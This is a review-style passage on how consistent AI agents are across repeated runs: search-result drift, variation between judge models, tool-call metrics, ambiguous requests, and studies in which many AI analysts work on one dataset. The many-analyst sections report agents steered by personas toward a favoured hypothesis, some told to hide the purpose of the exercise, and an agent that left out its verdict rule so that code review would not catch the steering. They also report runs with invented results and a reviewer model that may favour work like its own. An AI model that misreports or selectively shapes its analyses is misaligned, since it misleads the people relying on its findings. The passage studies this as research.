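Searching a fixed collection of documents is less realistic than searching the live web. *CAFE* (2026) notes that live search reflects how people browse but limits controlled evaluation. The documents in *BrowseComp-Plus* were chosen around its questions, so an agent may behave more consistently there than on the open web. *CORE* (2026) partly addresses this by also running the questions on a general collection of 553 million documents, built independently of the benchmark. Many evaluations use both fixed collections and live search. *QRAE* (Tan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests its method for shortening an agent's context on *BrowseComp-Plus* and on three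 benchmarks with online search. It runs the methods it compares one after another, so the search engine may have changed between methods on those three benchmarks.

### How much a search engine changes in a week

Using a fixed collection removes the effect of changes in the search engine, so that effect has to be measured separately. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), who introduce an open research agent in *DR Tulu*, sent Google 100 queries of the kind their agent makes, then sent them again about a week later. On average, only 6.0 of the top ten results appeared both times, and 2.9 were in the same position.

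The week's drift accounts for only about 1.7 of the four changed results. The other 2.3 changed almost at once. When the researchers sent queries twice in quick succession, only 7.7 of the top ten results matched, with 5.6 in the same position. Running two agents on the same afternoon therefore avoids the drift but leaves more than half of the variation. Zhai and colleagues relied partly on a short time window, though they also chose a search service meant to be consistent.

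Some of the changes are trivial. In the paper's example, a search for the American spy and novelist E. Howard Hunt returned his Amazon author page at two different addresses. If results were compared by address, this counts as a change even though it makes no difference to a reader. The overlap between two lists also doesn't measure how much the agent's answer changes, because a new result in tenth place may never affect the report, while one at the top may reverse it. Measuring that effect requires replaying the agent's run with each set of results.

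Shao and colleagues also repeated whole runs, using GPT-4.1 with their search tools. On 300 questions from 2Wiki, which require combining facts from several articles, the final answer differed between two runs 29.3% of the time. They label this as variation from inference, meaning the model's own output, but don't describe holding the search results fixed, so some of it may come from changes in Google's results.

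### When the judge also varies

All these measurements also include some variation from the judge. When GPT-4.1 graded the same 2Wiki runs twice, it marked 203 answers correct (67.67%) the first time and 199 (66.33%) the second, so at least four verdicts changed. Others may have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

In principle, a researcher can measure the judge's share by grading fixed trajectories repeatedly and subtracting. If the judge's errors are independent of the agent's variation, the variances add:

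variance of full runs = variance from the agent + variance from the judge

The three full runs and three regradings in *MM-ToolSandBox* allow this subtraction for two agents. For GPT-5.4, it is 1.21² − 0.95² = 0.56, which gives the agent a standard deviation of 0.75 points. For Kimi 2.6, it is 0.70² − 0.79² = −0.13. A variance can't be negative, and grading alone can't truly vary more than full runs do, because each full run includes one round of grading.

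The two tests seem to have used the same configurations, so a mismatch between them probably doesn't explain the result. For both models, the first grading gives the same score as the benchmark's main results. The only discrepancy is that the percentages in the grading test fit a total of 265 scenarios, while the released benchmark has 258, so the grading test may have used a slightly earlier version of the benchmark.

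The more likely explanation is that three repeats are too few. If scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 0.70 from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 4.4. Even if the judge caused half the variance of full runs, an experiment with three repeats of the judging and three full runs would show the judge varying more than the full runs one time in three. The subtraction for GPT-5.4 gave a plausible number, but it is just as unreliable.

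Comparing individual verdicts would help more than adding a few runs, for the same reason that Wang found task-by-task results much more precise than total scores. If a judge grades the same trajectories twice and changes its verdict on a share f of N scenarios, it adds a variance of about f/(2N) to the total score. Eight changed verdicts out of 258 would give a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Applying the same formula to the scenarios whose outcome changes between two full runs gives the variance from the agent and the judge together. Subtracting the judge's variance then gives an estimate of the agent's, which uses 258 comparisons instead of three total scores.

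Regrading can't detect a judge that makes the same mistakes every time. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, the default judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, passed 34 of 100 sampled trajectories, while the majority of three human experts passed 44. Changing the judge also affected the scores far more than repetition did. On the same trajectories, Claude 4.5 Opus, the best agent, scored 48.8% with the default judge, 53.5% with Gemini 3.0 Flash and 58.5% with Qwen 3.5-397B. The order of the agents hardly changed, so developers can mostly ignore the choice of judge if they only want to know which agent is better, but they have to check the judge against people if they want to know how often an agent succeeds.

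## Agents with fixed tools: the effect of ambiguous requests

A deep research agent's results can vary because its search engine's results do. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) removed this source of variation by using ten simulated tools that always return the same result for the same input, for tasks such as searching emails, looking up contacts and managing a calendar. The study tests whether an agent behaves the same way twice, so it counts every difference in the agent's actions, even harmless ones.

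The test has 19 office tasks. Fifteen are specific, such as finding Alice's email address and telling her that a meeting has moved to 3pm. The other four are deliberately ambiguous, such as "Get me ready for the investor call." Six models from 2024 and 2025 attempted each task ten times at temperature 1, for a total of 1,140 runs.

### Comparing two runs call by call

Tool-sequence similarity compares the names of the tools that two runs called, in order. The edit distance between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The similarity of two runs is

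1 − edit distance / length of the longer sequence

and the score for a task is the average over all pairs of runs.

Argument consistency compares the values the agent gave the tools in two runs. It pairs the runs' calls in order until the shorter run ends. Each pair's score is the number of arguments the two calls share divided by the number of distinct arguments across both, or zero if the calls are to different tools. The final score is the average over all pairs.

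Suppose a customer called Kim writes, "Refund my last order and email me." The last order Kim placed is A173, the last one delivered is A168, and each cost $40.

| Call | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find orders (customer: Kim) | Find orders (customer: Kim) |
| 2 | Refund (order: A173, amount: $40) | Refund (order: A168, amount: $40) |
| 3 | Send email (to: Kim, text: "Your refund is done") | Send email (to: Kim, text: "We have refunded you") |

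The tools match, so tool-sequence similarity is 1 − 0/3 = 1. The first calls share their only argument and score 1. The second calls contain three different arguments (A173, A168 and $40) and share one, so they score 1/3. The emails also score 1/3. Argument consistency is therefore (1 + 1/3 + 1/3)/3 = 0.56. Refunding a different order lowers the score by the same amount as rewording the email.

Now suppose run 2 makes the same calls as run 1, with the same arguments, but also checks the delivery status before issuing the refund. The sequences differ by one insertion and the longer one has four calls, so tool-sequence similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The extra call also moves the later calls back a step, so argument consistency compares a refund with a delivery check and an email with a refund. It falls to (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.33. A harmless lookup scores lower on argument consistency than refunding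 a different order. Yagubyan acknowledges the alignment problem and suggests that a better measure would separate the two effects.

### Similar tools, different arguments

Tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Tool-sequence similarity | Argument consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 4 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Combining several tools | 4 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
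| Finding information | 4 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Calculation | 3 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous | 4 | 0.79 | 0.52 |

Argument consistency averaged 0.72 on the specific tasks and 0.52 on the ambiguous ones. Yagubyan concludes that agents learn a stable procedure for each kind of task but vary in how they fill in the details. The gap between 0.87 and 0.69 is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the second measure is stricter. It counts "Alice" and "alice" as different even if the contact search ignores capital letters.

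The final messages were identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons, even when the agent had called the same tools, so an automated test that requires identical text would fail nearly every time. Yagubyan advises testing tool calls instead. But Kim's refunds show that the same sequence of tools can refund different orders, and that different sequences can have the same effect. It's safer to start with the effects. Only three of the ten simulated tools change anything, by sending emails, creating calendar events or creating notes. A tester could first compare who received an email and when the meeting is, then the lookups that led to those results, and finally the wording, if at all.

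### Clearer wording or a different model

Yagubyan also claims that clearer requests improve consistency more than a change of model does. The claim is based on two effect sizes for argument consistency, d = 0.74 for ambiguity and η² = 0.08 for the choice of model, but these are on different scales. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, and η² is the share of the total variance that lies between groups.

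To convert one to the other, let q be the share of tasks in the ambiguous group and set the variance within each group to 1. The variance between the two groups is then q(1 − q)d², so

η² = q(1 − q)d² / (1 + q(1 − q)d²)

With q = 4/19 and d = 0.74, q(1 − q)d² is 0.091, and η² is 0.091/1.091 = 0.08. The two effects are about the same size. For tool-sequence similarity, d is 0.58, which converts to an η² of 0.05. The choice of model had a larger effect there, with an η² of 0.15. Much of that probably comes from Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 0.71 while the other five models scored between 0.87 and 0.92.

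η² also depends on the share of requests that are ambiguous. If half were ambiguous, the same d of 0.74 would give an η² of 0.12, so a shop whose customers often write vague messages has more to gain from clearer wording.

The p-value of 0.001 overstates the evidence for the effect of ambiguity, because it rests on only four ambiguous tasks, and running each on six models doesn't produce 24 independent examples of ambiguity. The ambiguous tasks also differ from the others in more than clarity. Three of the four need an email search, where the agent has to make up its own search terms. The specific tasks about finding information also rely on searches, and they had the lowest argument consistency of the four specific categories.

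### Stable sequences and correct results

Yagubyan graded 77.1% of the runs as correct. The share was 90.2% for combinations of model and task with a tool-sequence similarity of at least 0.90, and 61.2% for the rest. Argument consistency did not correlate significantly with correctness (r = 0.12, p = 0.31), and Yagubyan calls argument variation benign.

The grading creates part of the link between similar tool sequences and accuracy. A run is graded correct only if the agent called every required tool, so a run that skips one is both wrong and less similar to the others. Easy tasks may also make an agent both more consistent and more accurate.

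The grading can also hide harm from differing tool arguments. For "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", an agent passes the tool check if it looks at the calendar at all, however it interpreted "prepare". A non-significant correlation also doesn't show that there is no correlation. The reported p-value is consistent with a calculation on about 75 combinations of model and task, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.34. That interval includes 0.32, the correlation for tool sequences.

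Most of the variation may well have been harmless, such as different search terms that found the same email. But a difference in an amount or a recipient always matters. An agent can choose the right tool and still act on the wrong target, for example by deleting the wrong database. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which gives agents incomplete instructions for running software systems, has a separate category for actions on the wrong target.

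*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested a nearly identical sequence measure and several alternatives on five models and 478 tasks in which agents use tools over several turns. Among the measures of agreement between runs, two typically predicted success best. One compares which tools the agent used, ignoring order and repetition. The other uses a second model to read both trajectories and judge whether they reached the same outcome. Both are less sensitive than edit distance to harmless changes of order, and the second can also take tool arguments into account.

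Yagubyan's advice on monitoring is less convincing. The paper recommends checking only the first two calls because, in 60% of cases where two runs differed, the first difference came there. But the runs were short, averaging 1.9 calls on easy tasks and 3.0 on hard ones. If first differences were spread evenly over three calls, two thirds would come in the first two. Harmful calls also tend to come late, because an agent usually looks things up before it pays someone or sends an email.

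### The same task with details removed

A fairer test of ambiguity keeps the task the same and changes only how much the agent knows about it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with 48 tasks and newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each task has a full version and six others in which the goal, the context or the rules are ambiguous or missing. In one task, for example, a request to count the lines in a file becomes a request for a suitable summary. Five models in four scaffolds attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

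A run succeeds if the agent completes the task as originally intended and obeys all the original rules. The last column below is calculated from the other two, because when three runs don't all agree, two of the three pairs disagree.

| Version of the task | At least one success in three | Three successes | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 85.0% | 67.0% | 12% |
| Ambiguous goal | 39.7% | 10.8% | 19% |
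| Missing goal | 23.8% | 3.4% | 14% |
| Ambiguous context | 42.9% | 14.2% | 19% |
| Missing context | 34.3% | 7.2% | 18% |
| Ambiguous rules | 43.3% | 23.5% | 13% |
| Missing rules | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An ambiguous goal made runs disagree more often, and the lower success rate alone doesn't explain this. Average success was 76.5% on the full version and 25.0% with an ambiguous goal. These are almost equally far from 50%, so the total variance is nearly the same (0.18 and 0.19), but the share that comes from differences between repeated runs rose from about 33% to 51%. The effect on behaviour is probably larger, because two runs that follow different wrong interpretations both fail and so count as agreeing.

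Removing the rules had the opposite effect. Agents completed these tasks as often as they completed the full versions, but they broke an unstated rule in every run they completed. In a scheduling task, for example, the full version forbids access to certain private material, and the version without rules doesn't mention it. It may be unfair to blame an agent for breaking a rule it never saw, but the result shows that missing information can produce perfectly consistent results that the user didn't want.

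A smaller test had similar results for Claude Opus 4.8. It used CAR-bench, a simulated in-car assistant that, according to *TRACE* (2026), has 58 tools and 19 policies. In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), Opus 4.8 worked with a program that checked its drafts. It solved eight of ten ambiguous tasks at least once in three runs, but only four in all three. Of ten ordinary tasks, it solved six at least once and five in all three. Ten tasks of each kind are too few to measure the difference well, and another language model plays the driver, so some of the variation may come from the driver's replies.

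None of these studies repeats Yagubyan's measurements on newer models. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for a related study of 20,400 trials with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The trials would test whether coding agents consistently open a relevant file of written instructions and how the wording of the task affects this.

### Stating the intended reading and running again

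When runs differ, the request may be ambiguous or the agent's reasoning may be unstable. To find out which, a developer can write an explicit request for each reading that the runs seem to have followed, then run the agent again on each one. This holds the interpretation fixed, much as a replay holds the search results fixed. If the results vary less, the ambiguity caused the variation. If they still vary when the request has only one sensible reading, the agent's reasoning is unstable.

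Suppose that in 20 runs of "Refund my last order", the agent refunds order A173 in 12 runs and order A168 in 8. The chance that two runs disagree is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%. The developer changes the request to "Refund the last order I placed", and the agent refunds A173 in 19 of 20 runs. The chance of disagreement falls to 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 10%, so most of the variation came from the ambiguity of "last".

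The developer should test the other reading too. If "Refund the last order I received" leads to A168 in only 11 of 20 runs, the agent probably has trouble working out delivery dates, and a clearer request won't fix that. Both causes may also be present, in which case a clearer request reduces the spread but doesn't eliminate it.

Ten runs of each version are usually too few to tell a real change from luck. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, luck alone would produce a change at least as large as from 6–4 to 9–1 about 30% of the time. With twenty runs of each version, it would produce a change at least as large as from 12–8 to 19–1 2% of the time.

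Rewording a request can change the result even when the request stays just as ambiguous. As a control, the developer can try an equally ambiguous version, such as "Please refund my most recent order". A paraphrase can remove the ambiguity by accident, so *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) makes only small changes to a question and treats disagreement among the answers as a sign of ambiguity. Unstable reasoning can cause the same disagreement, so the developer still needs to test an explicit version to tell the two causes apart.

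The test also can't reveal a reading that the agent never considers. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) argues that ambiguity depends on the model as well as the question. A model that knows of two *Jungle Book* films can recognise that a question about "the" film has two answers, while a model that knows of only one may give the same answer every time. Larger models tend to recognise more of the possible readings, so a larger model's answers to the same request could vary more.

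*Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026) automates a similar test for questions about patient databases. In "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?", "over 18" could refer to the patient's age now or at diagnosis. The system writes out several readings of a question, generates three database queries for each and compares the answers. It scores ambiguity by how much the answers differ between readings, and instability by how much they differ within the same reading. The paper recommends asking the user to clarify when ambiguity is high and having a person review the answer when instability is high.

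The obvious way to calculate instability is to subtract the ambiguity score from the total uncertainty. With their measure of entropy, this gave impossible negative values in 37–60% of cases. They instead calculate

S = A − C(B + εI)⁻¹Cᵀ

where A holds the similarities between answers, B the similarities between readings, and C records which answer came from which reading. I is the identity matrix, and ε is a small number that makes the inversion possible. The subtracted term is the similarity between answers that the readings explain. The instability score is the entropy of what is left.

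In a test of 2,180 answers, 1.5% were wrong when the ambiguity and instability scores were both low, 3.3% when only ambiguity was high, 3.8% when only instability was high, and 8.9% when both were high. The scores therefore help to find errors, but these rates don't show that ambiguity and instability need different treatment. When the system rewrote each question as its most plausible reading before answering, accuracy rose from 94.7% to 95.4% in one set-up and fell from 96.9% to 95.6% in another. Rewriting may have helped so little because the model had usually chosen the intended reading already, or because the system, not the user, decided which reading was most plausible.

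### When the agent should ask

In ordinary use, nobody may know that a request is ambiguous until the agent asks. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a set of 211 search questions, mostly in Chinese, with ambiguities at one to three points in the search. When an agent asks about an ambiguity, a simulated user gives it a clue.

Agents that searched and then asked got past 93.4% of the ambiguous points. Those that guessed straight away got past 56.5%, and those that kept searching and then guessed got past 51.9%. The agents chose when to ask, so the gap may partly reflect which ambiguities they noticed. But removing the ambiguity from the questions also raised accuracy by 27 to 40 percentage points in the five models tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 40.8% to 81.0%. (These are gains in accuracy. Tao and colleagues did not measure how much repeated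 runs varied.)

The models often failed to ask clarifying questions. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 per task, although about 95% of those were good. Reminding models that a request might be ambiguous raised average accuracy only from 28.6% to 33.7%. With the reminder, Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as often but was no more accurate.

Agents are least likely to ask about a rule they don't know exists. In *AM-Bench*, agents' questions received no reply, so Huang and colleagues estimated the value of asking by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the full version. This assumes that the user's answer would supply everything that was missing. With this replacement, success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the rules were missing. This is a reason for businesses to put their rules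 in the agent's standing instructions.

An agent that asks about everything would be tiresome, so evaluators also have to count unnecessary questions. *CLEAT* (2026) trains an agent to judge when a question is worthwhile. The agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask on 84% of all instructions, vague and clear. An agent can sometimes resolve an ambiguity without asking. For example, if the last order Kim placed is also the last one delivered, both readings of the request lead to the same refund.

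## Many AI analysts given one dataset

Competent researchers can analyse the same data and reach conflicting conclusions. For *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found a significant effect and nine did not. In 2022, Breznau and colleagues published the results of 73 teams that had used the same survey to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Teams can disagree without making mistakes, because an analyst has to decide which records to keep, what to measure and which statistical model to fit, and often more than one option is reasonable. Such studies also take a lot of labour. One in finance, with 164 teams, took about 27 person-years.

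AI agents can repeat a many-analyst study in hours. The agents are asked whether the data support a hypothesis, so a difference between runs is signal if it comes from a choice that a competent analyst could make either way.

### Five thousand analyses of three datasets

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave agents the soccer data, data from a trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and a series of American election surveys. The agents used the surveys to test whether people who watch more TV news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely. The prompt named the exact quantity to estimate, which removed much of the ambiguity that can make runs differ, and left all other choices to the agents.

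The researchers used four models and five personas, which are passages in the prompt that set the agent's attitude. One persona was neutral, one was skeptical of the hypothesis and one was favorable to it. The other two told the agent to search for the analysis that most strongly supported the hypothesis, and the more extreme one also told it to keep the purpose of the exercise out of its report. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read the full record of each run and rejected those with invented results, estimates of the wrong quantity or other serious faults. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed.

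The runs that passed still disagreed, and their estimates on the election surveys ranged from negative to positive. Runs with the most extreme persona supported the hypothesis more often than runs with the doubting one, by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 points on the programming trial. The difference between the doubting and believing personas was much smaller. The choice of model also changed the results, especially on the soccer data and the programming trial.

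The AI review caught some of the steering. It rejected 53% and 57% of runs with the two searching personas, compared with 21% to 23% for the others, which narrowed the differences in support but did not remove them. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts, and its own runs were rejected least often, at 18%. This may be because it was the best analyst or because it was lenient towards work like its own.

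The gaps of 34 and 66 points are effects of a changed prompt, not variation between identical runs.

### Following one conclusion through its choices

An agent with the soccer data has to decide what to do with players who have no skin-tone rating or a medium one (the sample), whether to adjust for a player's position (a covariate), whether to fit a linear or a logistic regression (the model), and how to calculate the standard error. If it estimates 12 extra red cards per 10,000 player-referee pairs, with a standard error of 5, the estimate is 2.4 standard errors from zero. This exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96, so the agent reports that the data support the hypothesis.

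This standard error treats every pairing as independent, but the same referee appears in many of them. Allowing for these clusters, as Miller does for related test questions, might raise the standard error to 7. The estimate of 12 would then be only 1.7 standard errors from zero, and the agent would report no support. The earlier choice of whether to adjust for position could have had the same effect. If adjusting had lowered the estimate to 9, it would have been 1.8 standard errors from zero even with the original standard error of 5.

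*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) extracts analysts' choices from their code to find which ones mattered in practice. It covers 204 of the soccer runs by Bertran and colleagues and 19 of the original human analyses. Language models mark each decision in a script, merge different descriptions of the same action, and group alternative options into "forks". Two options belong to the same fork if an analyst couldn't sensibly use both in one script.

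This produced 317 forks, most of which few analyses reached. The researchers call a fork pivotal if at least a quarter of the analyses reach it and the split between options is large enough. They measure the split by the effective number of options, 1/Σs², where s is the share of analyses that took each option, counting "never reached this fork" as an option. Their threshold is 1.5, so an 80–20 split falls just short at 1/(0.64 + 0.04) = 1.47, while a 75–25 split passes at 1.6. Seventeen forks were pivotal.

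How the agents calculated standard errors was the choice most strongly linked to the verdict. In analyses not used for fitting, the recorded choices accounted for about 29% of the variance in verdicts but only 8% of the variance in estimated effect size. Because the agents didn't make their choices at random, these links don't prove that any one choice caused a verdict.

Reading the code matters because the reports omit some decisions. The system recovered about 64% of the decisions in the agents' analyses and 53% of those in the human analyses when it had only the text. A fixed list of categories also misses decisions. When Bertran and colleagues tried to sort 1,120 decisions from the soccer runs into such a list, a third fit none of the categories.

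In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had AI agents re-analyse ten unnamed studies published in a management journal. In one study, the conclusion depended on the combination of sample and method for calculating standard errors. The published sample gave a p-value of 0.033, meaning that if there were no effect, a result at least this strong would turn up 3.3% of the time. The agents found a problem in how the sample had been built, and their various repairs raised the p-value to between 0.051 and 0.098, above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance. With a more conventional method for the standard errors, the repaired samples gave p-values of 0.020 to 0.047. The result therefore lost significance only when a repaired sample was combined with the less conventional method.

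### What review and imitation did to the spread

Before re-analysing those studies, Gao and Xiao ran a larger test with 150 Claude Code agents, 100 using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 using Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent received the same instructions and ten years of trading data for SPY, a fund that tracks the American stock market. They tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed. The interquartile range in the table is the width of the middle half of their estimates.

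| What the hypothesis concerned | Median trend per year | Interquartile range | Most important choice | Share of variance it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between buying and selling prices | −6.21% | 0.43 points | Logarithms or plain values | 88% |
| Volatility | +3.08% | 0.54 points | Logarithms or plain values | 21% |
| Market efficiency | −0.06% | 2.43 points | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
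| Trading volume | +5.84% | 10.69 points | Dollars or shares | 95% |

Nearly all the disagreement about volume came from whether agents measured it in dollars or shares. Agents that counted the dollars traded found growth of 6.1% a year, and agents that counted the shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be right, because dollar volume is the number of shares multiplied by the price, so it can grow while fewer shares change hands if the price rises enough.

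Many agents measured market efficiency by the correlation between one price change and the next, which should be zero in an efficient market. If this correlation goes from −0.02 to −0.03, its signed value falls but its distance from zero grows. Among the agents that used correlations, those that took the signed value found a median trend of −0.6% a year, and those that took the distance from zero found +1.6%. Gao and Xiao count both as valid, although the distance seems the better measure of efficiency, since a correlation in either direction makes prices predictable.

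The agents then received written reviews from other AI agents and revised their work. Many made real changes, and 42% switched to a different measure, but the spread of their estimates barely changed. Across the six hypotheses, 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away.

In the last stage, each agent saw the five highest-rated reports. Among agents that converged on the same kind of measure, the interquartile range shrank by 80% to 99%. Gao and Xiao attribute this mainly to imitation. On volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If 90 agents had been counting dollars and 60 counting shares before this stage, as was roughly the case at the start, these moves would have left 53 counting dollars and 97 counting shares. The group would have been about as divided as before, but with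 the majority counting shares instead of dollars. Agreement among agents counts as evidence only if they work separately.

### Giving the agent an opinion

The most extreme personas in the study by Bertran and colleagues openly asked for a particular result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether a belief is enough to change an agent's result. They gave agents a short paragraph for or against a view and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report.

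On the immigration question, agents with pro- and anti-immigration personas reported effects that differed by an average of 2.0 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share. The gap between human teams with opposing views on the same data was 2.8 points. The two groups of agents had nearly identical results in the first round, then diverged as they chose what to try next. Their choice of which model to report widened the gap. In one case, an anti-immigration agent took a negative result as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent blamed an almost identical result on differences between countries and planned to control for them.

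The researchers also shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real connection with welfare attitudes. The two personas' results still differed by 0.8 points, 40% of the gap on the real data.

Across four research questions, 86% of the 160 reports passed an AI review for major errors. At least two of three human reviewers passed 78% of a sample of 40. The human reviewers often disagreed with each other, so these pass rates are weak evidence that the analyses were sound, but they do suggest that a reader couldn't have spotted the steering from a single report.

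Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, got a different result on the same immigration question when they ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each. An anti-immigration persona changed the agents' methods but not their average estimates or their verdicts. The newer AI models may be harder to steer. The tasks also differed, since each agent in the study by Miao and colleagues had to pick one statistical model out of 100, which gives a belief more room to affect the result. Neither study tested either explanation.

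When Alizadeh and colleagues explicitly asked for findings that supported the hypothesis, the number of Claude Code runs that supported it rose from two in 20 to 18 in 20. The agent mostly left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Its estimates hardly changed, so checking the code would not have caught the problem.

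### Errors, defensible choices and steering

Two analyses of one dataset can differ because of a coding error, a defensible choice or a prompt that steered the agent. Only differences from defensible choices show how robust the conclusion is. Coding errors show how reliable the agent is, and steering shows how easily its user can influence it.

Cui and Alexander (2026) give examples of the first two in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*. They asked six models to write code to analyse public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, with ten attempts at each combination of model, temperature and prompt format. The models wrote the code without seeing its results, so they weren't full agents. When Gemini Flash 3 had to write a separate script for each step, every attempt failed because it handled file paths incorrectly, a coding error that provides no evidence about the appointments.

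Other attempts ran without trouble but gave different answers. The task was to find people who had been reappointed, and scripts broke ties between records in different ways, which changed which appointment they put first. Scripts also differed in whether they kept records with no organisation name. As a result, the estimated slopes fell into separate clusters, some positive and some negative. Estimates varied even at temperature zero. If the records don't show which of two appointments came first, either order is defensible, and a conclusion that depends on the order is fragile. Most attempts found no significant relationship, so the main conclusion usually stayed the same.

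A researcher can separate the three kinds of difference by fixing the bugs, rerunning the analysis with a neutral prompt and looking at the choices behind the remaining spread. Some bugs are hard to find because they produce plausible numbers instead of crashing the code. In the ten re-analyses by Gao and Xiao, reviewing agents found five errors serious enough to block the results and about 40 other major ones. One agent had labelled an invalid procedure as a randomisation test.

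Steering is harder to remove, because a steered agent can reach its answer using only defensible choices. The evidence of steering is then how often agents make each choice. Miao and colleagues found that measuring immigration by stocks (the immigrants already living in a country) tended to give negative estimates, while flows (new arrivals) tended to give positive ones. Pro-immigration agents used flows more often and stocks less often. Either measure is reasonable, and a steered run can usefully reveal that an option exists, but the number of steered runs that use it shouldn't count as evidence for it.

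Someone also has to decide which analyses are defensible, and that decision can change the result. In one of the ten published studies, the agents judged that the right test was one based on the study's random assignment, and none of the 180 valid analyses was significant. When Gao and Xiao repeated the work with a model from another company, its estimates agreed with the first model's, but it preferred a different test, and 38% of its analyses supported the published result.

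### Reasonable analyses or one model's habits

A specification is one complete set of analysis choices. A specification curve shows the estimates from many specifications in order of size, with the choices behind each estimate underneath. Miao and colleagues built a curve from 4,392 specifications for the immigration question. The estimates fell on both sides of zero, and 71% were negative.

They read this curve as a map of the analyses that researchers could reasonably have carried out. For any reported result, they calculate an "m-value", which measures how extreme the result is among those analyses. If F is the share of specifications with a result at or below the reported one and G the share at or above it, then

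m = 2 × min(F, G)

An m-value is like a p-value, except that it measures how extreme a result is among different analyses of the same data, rather than among new datasets analyzed the same way. If 2% of the specifications gave a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value would be 0.04. Among 897 specifications from human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random draws from the curve. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting by the humans.

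Another explanation is that agents use a narrower range of methods than experts do, in which case honest human analyses will often land at the edges of the agents' curve. In Gao and Xiao's study, all 150 agents estimated trends with the same basic kind of regression, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of human teams had chosen in a similar study. The wording of the instructions may have favoured the regression.

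The agents' choice of measure also depended strongly on the model. For market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used correlations, while every Opus agent used the variance ratio. For volume, 60 of the 150 Claude agents counted shares, compared with 34 of the 35 Codex agents. The one Codex agent that counted dollars got nearly the same answer as the Claude agents that did so, yet the interquartile range for volume was 10.7 points among the Claude agents and only 1.7 among the Codex agents. The data were just as ambiguous for Codex, but the interquartile range can miss a disagreement when fewer than a quarter of the agents choose the minority option, because both ends of the range can then fall within the majority's cluster.

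Alizadeh and colleagues dispute that agents' analyses are narrow. Their Claude Code runs produced 1,058 estimates and their Codex runs 359, compared with 342 from 20 human teams. But many estimates can still cover a narrow range. Only 3.8% of Claude Code's estimates were significantly positive, compared with 15.8% of Codex's and 19.4% of the human teams'. Codex came closer to the human mix of results while using ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs and logistic regression in almost none.

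Good evidence also supports the map. In the study by Miao and colleagues, about 80% of the human specifications used a type of statistical model that the agents also used. Rebuilding the curve with Codex gave m-values that ranked the human results in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93). But the model types are broad categories, and two AI systems can agree because they learned from the same literature. Two thirds of the runs behind the curve came from agents with a pro- or anti-immigration persona. The personas helped to cover more options, but the researchers' choice of personas partly determined how common each result was.

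Methods for mapping the analytic options also give different results from run to run. When Balaji and colleagues repeated the step that groups options into forks on identical input, the number of forks ranged from about 281 to 317, although the forks that many analyses reached were stable. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which examines claims from 306 papers, analysed each paper only once and had a single agent rate the options. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how much the lists and ratings would change on a second run.

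The spread is therefore better at showing that a conclusion is fragile than that it is robust. If two defensible analyses give opposite answers, the conclusion depends on which one is used, even if agents rarely choose one of them. But agents that all give the same answer may all be leaving out the same alternative analysis. Using models from several companies and asking human experts which methods are missing can both help.

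### Averaging the answers or fixing the method

It's tempting to deal with the disagreement by averaging. If the 90 Claude agents that didn't count shares all counted dollars, the average trend in volume would be

(90 × 6.1 + 60 × (−4.6)) / 150 = +1.8% a year

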